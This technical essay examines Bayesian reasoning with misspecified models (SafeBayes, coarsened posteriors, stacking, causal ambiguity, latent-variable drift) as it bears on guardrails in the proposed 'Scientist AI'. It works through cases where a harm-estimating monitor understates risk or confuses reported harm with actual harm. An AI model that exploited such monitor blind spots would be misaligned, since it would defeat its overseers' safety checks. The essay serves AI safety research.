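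With two models, the posterior recovers as tosses accumulate, but with infinitely many, some bad model may always happen to fit the data so far. Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that in a classification problem, the posterior can forever put most of its probability on a bad model, although which one keeps changing. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) also shows by example that giving prior probability to every neighborhood of the projection is not enough to make the posterior concentrate there.

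The classification problem was artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in ordinary linear regression. They simulated an outcome that depended on four features, each with a weight of 0.1, and applied Bayesian inference to models with up to 50 features. They tossed a fair coin for each data point. If it landed heads, the features and the outcome were all exactly zero; otherwise, the features were random and the outcome included noise with a variance of 1/20. All the models were false because they assumed the same noise variance for every data point.

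The space still contained a model whose expected squared error no other prediction rule could beat. It had the right four features, the right weights and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of zero and 1/20. But over the first 100 observations, the Bayesian's squared error averaged about three times that of this model. The posterior favored models with too many features, and its predicted error was smaller than its actual error. It eventually recovered, but much later when the space allowed 100 features. When the noise was the same everywhere, the Bayesian did very well with either limit.

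The cause was the half of the data that every good model predicts perfectly. Models that assume too little noise fit those points well, and because they all predict zero when all features are zero, their average is sharply peaked there. Elsewhere their weights differ, so their predictions differ and the average spreads out. The average therefore approximates the uneven noise, which no single model in the space can do. It has a lower log loss than the best single model, even though each model in it is poor and its squared error is high.

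This cannot happen if the space is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its models. For the regression problem, a convex space would have to allow noise that is a mixture of any number of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

They call their test case "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. The effect was smaller when the easy points had a little scatter. Several non-Bayesian methods of choosing a model, including common forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data. The experiment shows that a standard Bayesian method can fail badly even when a good model is available.

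### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to reduce the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h \mid D) \propto P_0(h)\,P(D \mid h)^{\eta}$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the data have no effect. With $\eta = 0.5$, the analyst who started from Beta(1, 1) would count her 20 harmless trials as 10 and forecast a harm probability of 8.3% instead of 4.5%.

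Their *SafeBayes* method chooses $\eta$ from the data. For each of 25 candidate values, it goes through the data in order, predicting each point from the adjusted posterior given the earlier points. It records the expected log loss of a model drawn at random from that posterior, then picks the $\eta$ with the smallest total. An ordinary Bayesian choice of $\eta$ would instead use the log loss of the averaged forecast. That choice fails in the regression problem because the averaged forecast has a low loss even when the individual models do not.

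In the experiments with false models, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy as it did when the model was correct. This is about as good as one could expect, because half the data points carried almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes in the main experiment and better in another. There is a convergence theorem for SafeBayes, but it applies to the average of the posteriors from all stages and requires a limit on how much any two models can disagree about an observation.

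SafeBayes makes the posterior more likely to converge to the projection, but it does not change the projection. In the three-outcome example, a learning rate of 0.4 would reduce A's gain to about 0.026 nats per observation, and the posterior probability of A would still converge to 1.

### Brittleness and coarsening

In 2015, Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan published theorems showing that a model can be very close to the truth, by some common measures, and still give answers that are far from right. When the data are precise measurements of a continuous quantity, a tiny change to a model can produce almost any posterior conclusion. Two analysts with nearly identical models and the same data can therefore reach opposite conclusions, however much data they have.

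Suppose a machine is safe under one theory and dangerous under another, and both theories give each recorded sensor value a probability of one in a million. An engineer takes 100 readings, all different. We then change the dangerous theory to give those 100 values probability zero and spread the freed probability over the rest. No event's probability changes by more than one in 10,000, but the readings now rule out the dangerous theory. If we had made the same change to the safe theory instead, the readings would rule out the safe theory.

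In 2017 Owhadi and Scovel found that the posterior can still be unstable when changes to the prior do not depend on the data. They studied such changes because of the objection that nobody would choose a theory by making a change that depends on readings the engineer has not yet taken.

A small error in the model can become decisive as data accumulate, even under a stricter measure of closeness than the theorems use. Another reply to the theorems is that their measure is too generous, because the changed theory gives probability zero to values that the original allows, which makes the KL divergence between them infinite. Suppose, then, that two versions of a theory never differ by more than 0.1% in the probability they give to any observation. Switching versions can change the theory's odds by a factor of at most 2.7 after 1,000 independent observations, but by a factor of about 22,000 after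 10,000.

Jeffrey Miller, who wrote the detailed proof of Doob's theorem, and David Dunson proposed a remedy in 2019. Their *coarsened posterior* conditions on the event that data from the model would be close to the observed data, and not on an exact match. If KL divergence measures closeness and the tolerance has an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$, the result is approximately

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P_0(h)\,P(D \mid h)^{\alpha/(\alpha+n)}$$

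However large $n$ gets, the data count for at most $\alpha$ observations. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the 0.1% difference between the two versions could change the odds by a factor of at most about 2.7.

In the three-outcome example with $\alpha = 50$, the odds in favor of A level off at about 26 to 1, so B's posterior probability stays at almost 4%. The average forecast of harm is still only 0.13%. A guardrail that used the highest forecast from any model with at least 1% of the posterior would give the correct figure of 1%, because B happens to be right about harm even though it is false.

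Coarsening also has a drawback, since an analyst whose model is correct eventually stops learning. Someone has to choose $\alpha$, which expresses how wrong they expect the model to be. A Predictor trained towards a coarsened posterior would still have a single best answer to each query, but this answer would depend on $\alpha$ as well as on the prior and the hypothesis space.

### Does a space of all programs contain the truth?

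These problems would not arise for Scientist AI if its hypothesis space contained the truth, as Bengio and colleagues require. They base their case partly on the Church–Turing thesis, the idea that a program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and conclude that programs can express every known scientific model.

This is a good reason to think that the space contains every theory scientists have written down. But scientific theories are usually approximations. For example, a program can express Newton's theory of gravity, which gets the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong. Realizability requires some program to reproduce the world's probabilities exactly, which is a stronger claim that the Church–Turing thesis does not imply.

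Taken literally, the requirement fails in ordinary cases. In the paper's formal definition, each variable depends on finitely many other variables and finitely many fair coin tosses. The probability of each of its values, given its causes, is therefore a whole number divided by a power of two, and no such fraction equals 1%. With ten tosses, the closest is 10/1,024, about 0.98%.

This failure has little effect. The KL divergence between the two rates is about 0.000003 nats, so the difference takes about 360,000 observations to add up to one nat. Programs with more tosses come even closer. If the true process is computable, programs can approximate it as closely as one likes. The space also nearly satisfies the convexity condition that the regression models violated, because a program can toss coins at each observation to choose which of two models to follow. So if the world is computable,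 the assumption is a reasonable approximation for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

A correct hypothesis must describe both nature and the probabilities with which records were selected, because $P^*$ in the paper also governs which statements enter the dataset. If people report only one harm in ten and every hypothesis assumes complete reporting, the hypothesis space is misspecified even if one hypothesis describes the physics perfectly.

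### Limited computing power

The assumption that the hypothesis space contains a true theory is much less plausible for a machine we could build. The space may contain a program that simulates every molecule in a chemical plant, but no computer can run it. The theories a computer can use are simplifications, so they are false. Bengio and colleagues recognize part of this when they note that scarce data and computing power leave several theories in competition, such as physics and chemistry.

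One way to represent the limit is to remove every theory that the machine cannot run. The exact posterior over the remaining theories would then approach their KL projection where the convergence theorems apply, and it could understate a rare harm as model A does. Its total log loss would still be guaranteed to stay within $\ln(1/w)$ of the best remaining theory's, but its probabilities would no longer be guaranteed to approach the true ones. A trained network may do worse, because it only approximates a posterior.

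Bengio and colleagues reply that they state their accuracy guarantees only for the limit of enough data and computation. Before that limit, they recommend safety margins. For example, if the Predictor's answers are within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior, a guardrail that should block actions with a posterior harm probability above 1% can block every action whose predicted harm probability is above 0.7%. They also use an Explainer, a component that proposes relevant unobserved facts so that the Predictor can average over them.

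Nobody can check the 0.3-point margin directly, because nobody can compute the posterior, and the paper leaves quantifying this error to later work. The margin also covers only the Predictor's distance from the posterior. If the posterior is certain of model A, a margin of 0.3 points around its 0.1% risk estimate still permits an action whose true risk is 1%.

They assume convergence on most queries, weighted by how likely each is to come up in deployment. They acknowledge that answers to rare queries may remain overconfident, and compare these answers to established theories that fail when tested under new conditions. A new kind of hazard is likely to produce such rare queries.

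Simplified theories also make another requirement harder to meet. Bengio and colleagues require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, on the grounds that the laws of nature do not change. This is plausible for fundamental physics but much less so for a rule such as "this type of action causes harm in 1% of cases", which can become inaccurate when operators, software or incentives change. A machine that cannot calculate from fundamental physics has to rely on many such rules.

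### A predictor inside the world it models

A deployed Predictor becomes part of the world that its hypotheses describe, which creates a difficulty for realizability. No computer can calculate an exact posterior over unrestricted programs, just as none can run Solomonoff's predictor. If the world contained a machine that reported such a posterior, and its reports affected events, then perhaps no program could reproduce that world. A trained network avoids this problem in principle, since it is a program. But a hypothesis that reproduced the network's behavior exactly could be as large as the network, which would then have to reason about hypotheses of that size.

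Bengio and colleagues avoid much of this by treating each released prediction as an intervention. A causal model then has to specify what would happen if the system released the answer $q$, but not how the system arrived at $q$. They also exclude any causal model in which the current Predictor's released answers influence its own training data. The posterior for a given training run is then well defined and not circular.

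The circularity returns when the system has to choose which answer to release. Bengio and colleagues want an answer that remains accurate after people have reacted to it. In their notation, $\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x)$ is the released answer, and the condition is

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \text{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

Suppose operators take precautions whenever the forecast probability of harm is at least 1%. The risk is 0.2% with precautions and 3% without them. A forecast of 0.2% therefore leads to a risk of 3%, and a forecast of 3% leads to a risk of 0.2%. No forecast matches the risk it leads to, even if the Predictor's estimates of both risks are exact. Bengio and colleagues then allow the surrounding software to release the answer that comes closest. Here that is 1%, which is 0.8 percentage points above the resulting risk of 0.2%.

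## Wrong hidden variables and wrong causes behind good predictions

A model can give the right probability to everything anyone records and still be wrong about what causes what. Suppose an AI agent proposes turning on detailed logging on a server. Let $X = 1$ when logging is on and $Y = 1$ when the server is overloaded. In the records, $X$ and $Y$ are each 1 half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. Logging may overload the server, or the software may turn on logging when it detects an overload.

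Both models give 45% to each of the two matching combinations and 5% to each mismatch, so they assign the same probability to any set of records. Their posterior odds therefore stay at the prior odds. But they predict different results if the agent acts. The notation $\text{do}(X=1)$ means setting $X$ to 1, as opposed to observing that it is 1. $P(Y=1 \mid \text{do}(X=1))$ is 0.9 if logging causes overload, but 0.5 if overload causes logging, because turning on logging by hand doesn't change the load.

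An analyst who gives the first model a prior probability of $p$ forecasts an overload with probability $0.5 + 0.4p$. A guardrail against actions that at least double the odds of an overload would block this one if $p$ is at least 42%.

### Equivalent graphs and hidden common causes

The tie is exact because each model came with fixed probabilities. If the analyst has to estimate them, the records can shift the odds a little. Suppose she gives each model flat priors on its three unknown probabilities, and the server is overloaded only 10% of the time, with logging still on half the time. The odds then level off at 2.8 to 1 in favor of "overload causes logging". This shift comes entirely from how the two flat priors spread probability over the possible records, and other priors would give a different figure.

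The same thing happens with more variables. Two causal graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences among the measured variables. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed in 1990 that, without hidden causes, two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, meaning two unlinked variables that both cause a third. Suppose the analyst also records when a large batch job runs. If the job and logging each cause overload independently, they are unrelated overall but become related once we know whether the server is overloaded. No chain through overload has this pattern, so the analyst can establish from these records that logging causes overload.

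That conclusion requires that no unmeasured variable affects both logging and overload. With only $X$ and $Y$ on record, a batch job might be turning on logging and overloading the server. If any such hidden cause is possible, we can only say that

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid \text{do}(X{=}1)) = P(X{=}1, Y{=}1) + P(X{=}0,\ Y \text{ would be 1 if } X \text{ were 1})$$

The first term is 0.45. The second could be anything from 0 to 0.5, because nobody observed what logging would have done while it was off. The effect is therefore only partially identified, between 0.45 and 0.95.

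The hypothesis space for Scientist AI contains such ties. Bengio and colleagues mention two models of a weight, one in which the figure in kilograms determines the figure in pounds and one in which the pounds determine the kilograms. This tie is harmless because nobody can change one figure without changing the other. Bengio and colleagues also intend to exclude models in which a later event causes an earlier one. That would help in the server example if the records were precise enough to show whether logging or overload came first, but timing would still not rule out a hidden batch job that starts both.

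### Hidden variables that absorb a model's faults

A *latent variable* is one that a model uses but nobody observes, such as how much a shopper wants a cold drink. Steinhardt (2017), in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, explains what happens to these variables when the model is wrong. His example is a model that infers shoppers' preferences from their purchases but has no data on the weather.

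Suppose a shopper buys a cold drink on 95% of warm days and a hot one on 95% of cool days, and half the days are warm. A standard choice model gives drinks the utilities $u_{\text{cold}}$ and $u_{\text{hot}}$, and sets

$$P(\text{buys cold}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_{\text{cold}} - u_{\text{hot}})}}$$

If the model leaves out temperature, the data show only that the woman buys cold drinks half the time, and the best fit is a utility difference of zero. The true difference is about 2.9 every day, in favor of cold drinks on some days and hot drinks on others. The fitted model predicts her average purchases perfectly, but it implies that she is indifferent when she has strong preferences. A shop that relied on it might sell only hot drinks during a heat wave.

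Besides this narrowing of utilities, Steinhardt lists two other possible effects of leaving temperature out of the model. The model may become less certain about everyone's utility, or it may attribute temperature's effect to something that correlates with warm weather, such as sunglasses. In each case, "utility" takes whatever value makes up for the missing variable. This would not matter if the analyst wanted only a sales forecast for similar days.

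One reader of the essay objected that a capable learner would keep trying other models until one fitted. The objection is fair for the shopper if her receipts are dated, since her purchases would vary with the seasons. It doesn't apply to the server, because both models already fit.

Sometimes an additional measurement shows that a hidden variable is wrong. Psychologists often explain several questionnaire answers $X_i$ by one hidden trait $\eta$, such as depression, with $X_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$. They estimate the trait and treat it as a cause of some outcome $Y$. In the conference slides *Discussion*, Imai (2021) points out that this model cannot distinguish two causal graphs for the trait, but that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt derived a test of the causal reading. Such a test uses the fact that if the answers are related to $Y$ only through $\eta$, the covariance of $X_i$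 with $Y$ is $\lambda_i$ times the covariance of $\eta$ with $Y$. An answer with twice the $\lambda$ must then have twice the covariance with $Y$. If a question about sleep breaks this pattern, poor sleep probably has its own connection with the outcome.

### Inferring what people want

For people who want AI systems to do what humans value, the most important latent variables are human preferences. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers them from behavior. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behavior alone cannot determine a person's preferences, even if an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

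Let $\pi$ be the complete description of a person's behavior. A reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$ turns wants into behavior, so $p(R) = \pi$. Suppose a technician skips a safety check whenever he is in a hurry. He may want the check done but forget under pressure. He may be perfectly rational and want to skip it. He may want it done but reliably choose whatever he wants least. Or he may want nothing and act from habit. All four explanations produce the same $\pi$, so we could not distinguish them even by experimentally putting him in new situations.

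A preference for short descriptions doesn't rescue the sensible account. Let $K$ again stand for the length of the shortest program. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can run one on the other to get the behavior, so for any pair that fits,

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c$$

Now take the rational planner and a reward $R_\pi$ that pays 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else. To write down this pair, one needs only $\pi$ and a few fixed instructions:

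$$K(p_{\text{rational}}, R_\pi) \le K(\pi) + c' \le K(p, R) + c + c'$$

The explanation that the technician wants to do exactly what he does is therefore at most a constant longer than the shortest possible explanation of his behavior. A true description of his values and his lapses may well be longer, because it has to separate the two as well as reproduce his behavior.

Researchers usually get around this by assuming a planner, but any error in the assumed planner then changes the wants they infer. In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied how far behavior can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred rewards go wrong. Some mistakes are harmless, such as misjudging how noisy someone's choices are, which multiplies every difference in reward by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. A mistake about patience does more damage. Suppose a man takes a reward of 10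 today over one of 15 next year because he values next year's rewards at half. An analyst who assumes that he values them at 90% concludes that the later reward is worth less than 11.1 to him.

### Neural networks and the orbits of planets

Experiments can partly settle whether trained networks learn the right hidden variables, and planetary motion is a good test because physicists know what those variables are. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million parameters and learned to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on systems it had not seen.

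The researchers then trained the network further to output the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had already represented masses and distances should have needed few examples. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. The researchers repeated the training with 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. On five samples of simulated systems, the search returned five different formulas, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. For a comparison model that received the true masses and positions, the search found Newton's law every time.

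The formulas are weak evidence, because a formula search will return one even when the predictions follow no law. The important evidence is that the forces were wrong, and that the errors differed between samples.

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on moves from the board game Othello, then asked them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often had errors, yet the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. This suggests that the networks learned which moves were legal rather than the exact board, which is possible because different boards can allow the same moves. When the researchers taught the transformer new labels that depended only on the board, it was worse than an untrained copy at giving different boards different labels. The transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained copy scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

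In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure with orbits. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing indicated which tokens were close in space. They found that a linear readout of the network's token representations recovered true position with an $R^2$ of only 0.86 (1 would be perfect). A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance if it doesn't represent distances accurately.

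They trained new transformers on simpler simulated orbits, with continuous coordinates and noise added to the past positions. What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Past positions available | Force, $R^2$ | Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

When given 100 positions, the network in effect fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have, but when given only two, it represented the force, as in Newton's theory. This partly rebuts the earlier result by showing that a transformer can learn a coherent account of orbits. But the network that represented the force predicted less accurately, because an estimate from two noisy positions is less reliable than one from 100. Someone choosing between the two networks by prediction error would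 therefore have chosen the one that fitted ellipses.

Liu and colleagues picked two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two, so they supplied part of the theory themselves. They also had to know which quantities to look for, and reading a quantity out of the network doesn't show that the network uses it, only that it is present. They speculate that the force-based network will do better in unfamiliar situations. A collision that changes a planet's course would probably be one such situation.

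### How Scientist AI is meant to keep its meanings

Scientist AI depends on its hidden variables having their ordinary meanings, because a guardrail has to assess harm itself, not what somebody wrote about it. Bengio and colleagues have three answers to this problem. The first is a training rule that the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record shows that a source claimed X. This trains the Predictor to judge whether claims are true, even in fields where nobody has recorded a verified fact.

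The second answer is to assume that, with enough data, most of the posterior should be on causal models in which facts explain much of that data. They call this assumption factual latent dominance. They argue that people usually make claims because of how the world is. If a compound is toxic, that one fact can explain papers, warning labels and hospital reports in many languages, and a model without it would need a separate explanation for each. Facts also have to be consistent with each other, whereas people can make claims that contradict each other.

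The third is *semantic anchoring*. The words "the compound is toxic" name both the hidden fact and the content of the claims about it. If the Predictor gave the words another meaning, that meaning would take extra bits to describe and would generally account less well for the paraphrases, translations, measurements and deductions that surround the claim.

This is a good argument against arbitrary meanings, but it is weaker against a meaning that tracks the records closely. For example, the dataset mostly contains reports, and "harm that somebody would report" explains them at least as directly as "harm" does. Only direct measurements of unreported harm would count against this meaning, and these are scarce. The number of extra bits needed to specify it depends on the language of the prior. *Natural Latents* studies a general form of this difficulty, in which two Bayesian agents agree on every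 prediction but use different hidden variables. It examines when one agent can guarantee that its variables are a function of the other's.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a builder can impose the training rule but that including a variable does not fix its meaning. They treat factual latent dominance, and the further assumption that the trained Predictor will cover the intended readings of statements, as premises. They give informal arguments for both and propose tests, but report no results. To test factual latent dominance, researchers would inspect the Explainer's proposals and compare the Predictor's answers to "X is true" and "someone claimed X" across contexts. To test whether statements have their intended meanings, they would check that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation and are consistent across statements that contradict or entail one another, including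 in fields where the training data contained mostly claims.

A Predictor that treated every question about harm as one about reported harm could pass the paraphrase and translation tests, because it would make the same substitution in every wording. It would probably pass most entailment tests too, since a reported death is also a reported harm. Comparing "harm occurred" with "someone reported harm" is more promising. This would expose the substitution if the testers used cases where they knew of unreported harms about which the Predictor had no information.

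When asked in his 2025 talk which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio pointed to the possibility that the meanings of latent variables drift. He said he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested checking the meanings against those of an ordinary language model. That check would catch unusual interpretations but miss any confusion between facts and reports that the language model shares.

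### Will this action cause harm?

Even with the right meanings, an AI system might represent something about the world that its answers leave out. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting a system to report what it represents *eliciting latent knowledge*. The problem arises because people can train a system directly only on questions whose answers they can check. A network might internally distinguish real harm from reported harm but, when asked how likely harm is, still give the probability of a report, because that answer would have matched its training data.

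Bengio replies that the Predictor need not reveal everything it represents, provided its confident answers are right. He treats it as a classifier that outputs "true", "false" or "unknown". If it is trained only on statements that are certainly true or false, with enough data and computing power, it should at worst output "unknown" when it could have output "true" or "false". A guardrail can handle an "unknown" by refusing the action.

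Future harm is rarely certain either way, so he instead asks about statements such as "The posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95." That statement is either true or false, and the argument covers a confident answer to it. But the answer is about the posterior, which can differ from the real probability. In the server example, an analyst with even prior odds on the two models has a posterior probability of exactly 0.7 for an overload after turning on logging. A perfect Predictor could assign complete confidence to the claim that this posterior lies between 0.69 and 0.71, although the real probability is 0.9 under one model and 0.5 under the other.

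Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved the problem of latent knowledge, and that some internal representations may never be put into words. They argue that their safety bound can tolerate this and some drift in meaning, because it concerns only coordinated errors. They illustrate how rare such coordination might be with a harm that requires 10,000 separate misjudgments, each with a 1% chance, which gives a probability of $10^{-20{,}000}$. They add that the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for errors of meaning. If the word "harm" has come to mean reported harm, that single mistake lowers the risk estimate in every case where harm would go unreported. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a systematic error would be dangerous, and expect it to be rare among Predictors with similar loss.

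### What experiments add

Deliberately changing a system can settle causal questions that passive records leave open. Suppose an operator turns on logging at ten randomly chosen times. If the server is overloaded at nine of them, the results favor "logging causes overload" over "overload causes logging" by about 40 to 1. If it is overloaded at five, they favor "overload causes logging" by about 165 to 1. Because the times are random, a hidden batch job cannot be causing both the logging and the overload in this experiment.

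Steinhardt makes a similar proposal for latent variables. He would call a variable's value good if it leads to accurate predictions in many situations that could have arisen, including ones where someone intervenes. The value inferred for a shopper's utility would then have to match reality in every feature that would show up in any of those situations. He concedes that it is unclear how to train a model for this, since we rarely have data on situations that did not happen. A reader added that predictions about those situations need a correct model as much as any others do.

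The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, which can include other people's experiments, such as clinical trials, but it runs no experiments of its own during training. Bengio compares it to a theoretical scientist whose predictions might later help people plan experiments. Bengio and colleagues also want to train the Predictor on questions of the form "what if someone did this?", which they would generate from sampled causal models. This would teach it to work out what a causal model implies, but would add no evidence about which model is right. They suggest real experiments only to show the effects of released predictions in toy settings.

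Experiments are also limited by how their outcomes are measured. In the earlier example of an incident log that is either complete or records one harm in ten, an operator could decide by coin toss when to use the action. If the log then records harm in 0.5% of cases with the action and 0.1% without it, the action makes harm five times as frequent, as long as the log misses the same share of harms in both groups. The real rate with the action could still be either 0.5% or 5%, and someone would have to visit a sample of the sites and count unreported harms to find out which.

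## Averaging and stacking models when none is true

Someone with several imperfect models can combine their forecasts instead of relying on one. The standard Bayesian method is *Bayesian model averaging*. Let $M_1, \ldots, M_K$ be the models, each of which may contain unknown parameters $\theta_k$ with their own prior, and let $y$ be the data. The forecast for a new observation $\tilde y$ is

$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \sum_k p(M_k \mid y)\,p(\tilde y \mid y, M_k), \qquad p(M_k \mid y) \propto P_0(M_k)\,p(y \mid M_k)$$

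A model's weight is proportional to its prior probability times its *marginal likelihood*, which is its likelihood averaged over the prior for its parameters: $p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\,p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\,d\theta_k$. The engineer who considered harm rates of 10% and 1% and forecast 2.2% was averaging two models with no free parameters.

*Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) criticizes Bayesian model averaging because its weights can depend heavily on the width of the priors inside the models, as in the earlier example of a theory that allows any value between $-A$ and $A$. Another problem is that when every model is false, nearly all the weight usually goes to the model closest to the truth in KL divergence as data accumulate, so the average becomes a forecast from a single false model.

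### Whether the truth is on the list

In their 1994 textbook, José-Miguel Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three situations. A problem is *M-closed* if one of the candidate models generated the data, although nobody knows which. It is *M-complete* if the analyst can conceive of the true model but leaves it out of the candidates, perhaps because it is too slow to compute or too hard to explain. It is *M-open* if she knows that none of the candidates is true and cannot write down the true model.

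The engineer's problem is M-closed if the harm rate really is 10% or 1%. It is M-complete if she has an accurate simulator of the whole plant but uses two simple formulas for daily decisions, and M-open if harm depends on operators' habits that nobody knows how to model.

Statisticians do not fully agree on the boundary between M-complete and M-open, as *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes. Bertrand Clarke, who commented on the paper by Yao and colleagues, would reserve "M-open" for data that no probability distribution describes.

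Outside the M-closed case, it is unclear what the weights $p(M_k \mid y)$ mean. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the main objection to averaging in such cases is that it seems contradictory to assign prior probabilities to models known to be false. The practical defense is that an average over many models can approximate a truth that none of them contains. But this benefit disappears once the weights concentrate on one model.

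### Choosing weights by their forecasts

*Stacking* avoids this concentration by scoring the combined forecast. David Wolpert introduced the method in 1992 for single-number predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions. Let $y_{-i}$ be the data without observation $i$. The stacking weights are

$$\hat w = \arg\max_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

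where the weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Each observation is left out of the data used to predict it, since otherwise a flexible model could earn weight by fitting that observation. A model with a poor overall record can still receive weight if it does well where the others do badly.

An exact calculation would require fitting every model $n$ times. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and draw parameter values $\theta^1, \ldots, \theta^S$ from its posterior. To undo the influence of observation $i$, they weight each draw by $r_i^s = 1/p(y_i \mid \theta^s, M_k)$, which gives

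$$p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k) \approx \frac{\sum_s r_i^s\, p(y_i \mid \theta^s, M_k)}{\sum_s r_i^s}$$

A few draws that make $y_i$ very improbable can dominate these sums. The researchers therefore fit a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution to the largest weights and replace them with smoothed values. If the estimated tail is too heavy (a shape parameter above 0.7), the approximation is unreliable, and they refit the model without $y_i$.

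### Two wrong models of a fair coin

Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, but one model gives heads a probability of 0.2 and the other gives 0.7. The KL divergences from the truth are 0.223 and 0.087 nats, so Bayesian averaging favors the 0.7 model. From even prior odds, 50 heads in 100 tosses favor it by about 800,000 to 1. With more tosses, the averaged forecast converges to 0.7 instead of the true 0.5.

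If stacking gives the 0.7 model a weight of $w$, the combined probability of heads is $0.2(1-w) + 0.7w = 0.2 + 0.5w$. The log score is highest when this equals the observed share of heads, provided that share is between 0.2 and 0.7. If half the flips are heads, $w = 0.6$, so the 0.2 model gets a weight of 0.4 and the forecast is 0.5.

These weights are not the probabilities that each model is true. If they were, there would be a 60% chance that the coin always has a 0.7 probability of heads and a 40% chance that it always has 0.2. The probability of ten heads in a row would then be $0.6 \times 0.7^{10} + 0.4 \times 0.2^{10}$, or about 1.7%, but the true figure is about 0.1%. The weights work for one toss at a time because they were scored on predictions of single tosses.

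### Experiments and objections

In one simulation, Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models had means of 1 to 8 and the same variance as the data. Bayesian averaging settled on the model with mean 3, while stacking kept a combination of models and had a better log score except in extremely small samples. With 15 observations, adding copies of the model with mean 4 had essentially no effect on stacking but made Bayesian averaging worse, because each copy received its own prior weight.

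No mixture of the eight models is exactly right. A 60:40 mixture of the models with means 3 and 4 has the correct mean, but its variance is 1.24 instead of 1. Robert Winkler and three coauthors pointed out in a comment that averaging the two models' quantiles in the same proportions gives the true distribution exactly, so the analyst also has to choose how to combine the models.

A second simulation used an outcome that depended on 15 predictors, with sample sizes from 5 to 200. When each model contained only one predictor, stacking gave the best forecasts of the seven methods compared. When the list included the true model, most methods recovered it in large samples, but Bayesian averaging did much worse. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the parameters, so in practice averaging can perform poorly even in an M-closed problem.

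They also combined eight models of whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh switched away from wells contaminated with arsenic. One flexible model received most of the weight, but a simple one received 9%, even though it is a special case of the flexible one. That 9% would make little sense as the probability that the simple model is true, since the flexible model is true whenever the simple one is. Yao and colleagues explain that the flexible model's curve bends implausibly at short distances and that the simple model helps flatten it.

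Some commentators showed where stacking fails. Merlise Clyde moved the true mean in the first simulation from 3.4 to 42. Bayesian averaging then selects the model with mean 8, and stacking can do no better, because every combination of the candidates is far from the true distribution.

Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide tested 30 polynomial models on 50 points, about half of which were exactly zero. The true curve was flat. Stacking produced a spurious curve, though a milder one than Bayesian averaging, while SafeBayes stayed close to the truth. Stacking needed about 80 points to perform as well as SafeBayes, and Bayesian averaging needed about 120. They blame the log score, under which a blend of individually bad models can score well. They acknowledge that they may have biased the comparison by using only simulated datasets on which stacking's diagnostic showed no instability. Yao and colleagues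 reply that users should choose a score that suits their purpose.

Haakon Bakka and six coauthors objected that stacking weights can be arbitrary. When they compared models of where fish larvae live, a few observations largely determined the ranking, and five of the six models were statistically indistinguishable. Stacking would still have assigned definite weights to all of them.

### The score and the held-out cases

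The choice of score can change a safety decision. In the earlier example with three outcomes, model A puts the harm rate at 0.1% when it is actually 1%, while model B has the right harm rate but gives success too high a probability. Bayesian averaging converges to A. With unlimited data, stacking gives the following results under three scores, each of which rewards honest reporting of probabilities.

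| Score | Weight on B | Forecast of harm | Guardrail at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score for all three outcomes | 19% | 0.27% | permits |
| Quadratic score for all three outcomes | 2.5% | 0.12% | permits |
| Log score for harm or no harm only | 100% | 1% | blocks |

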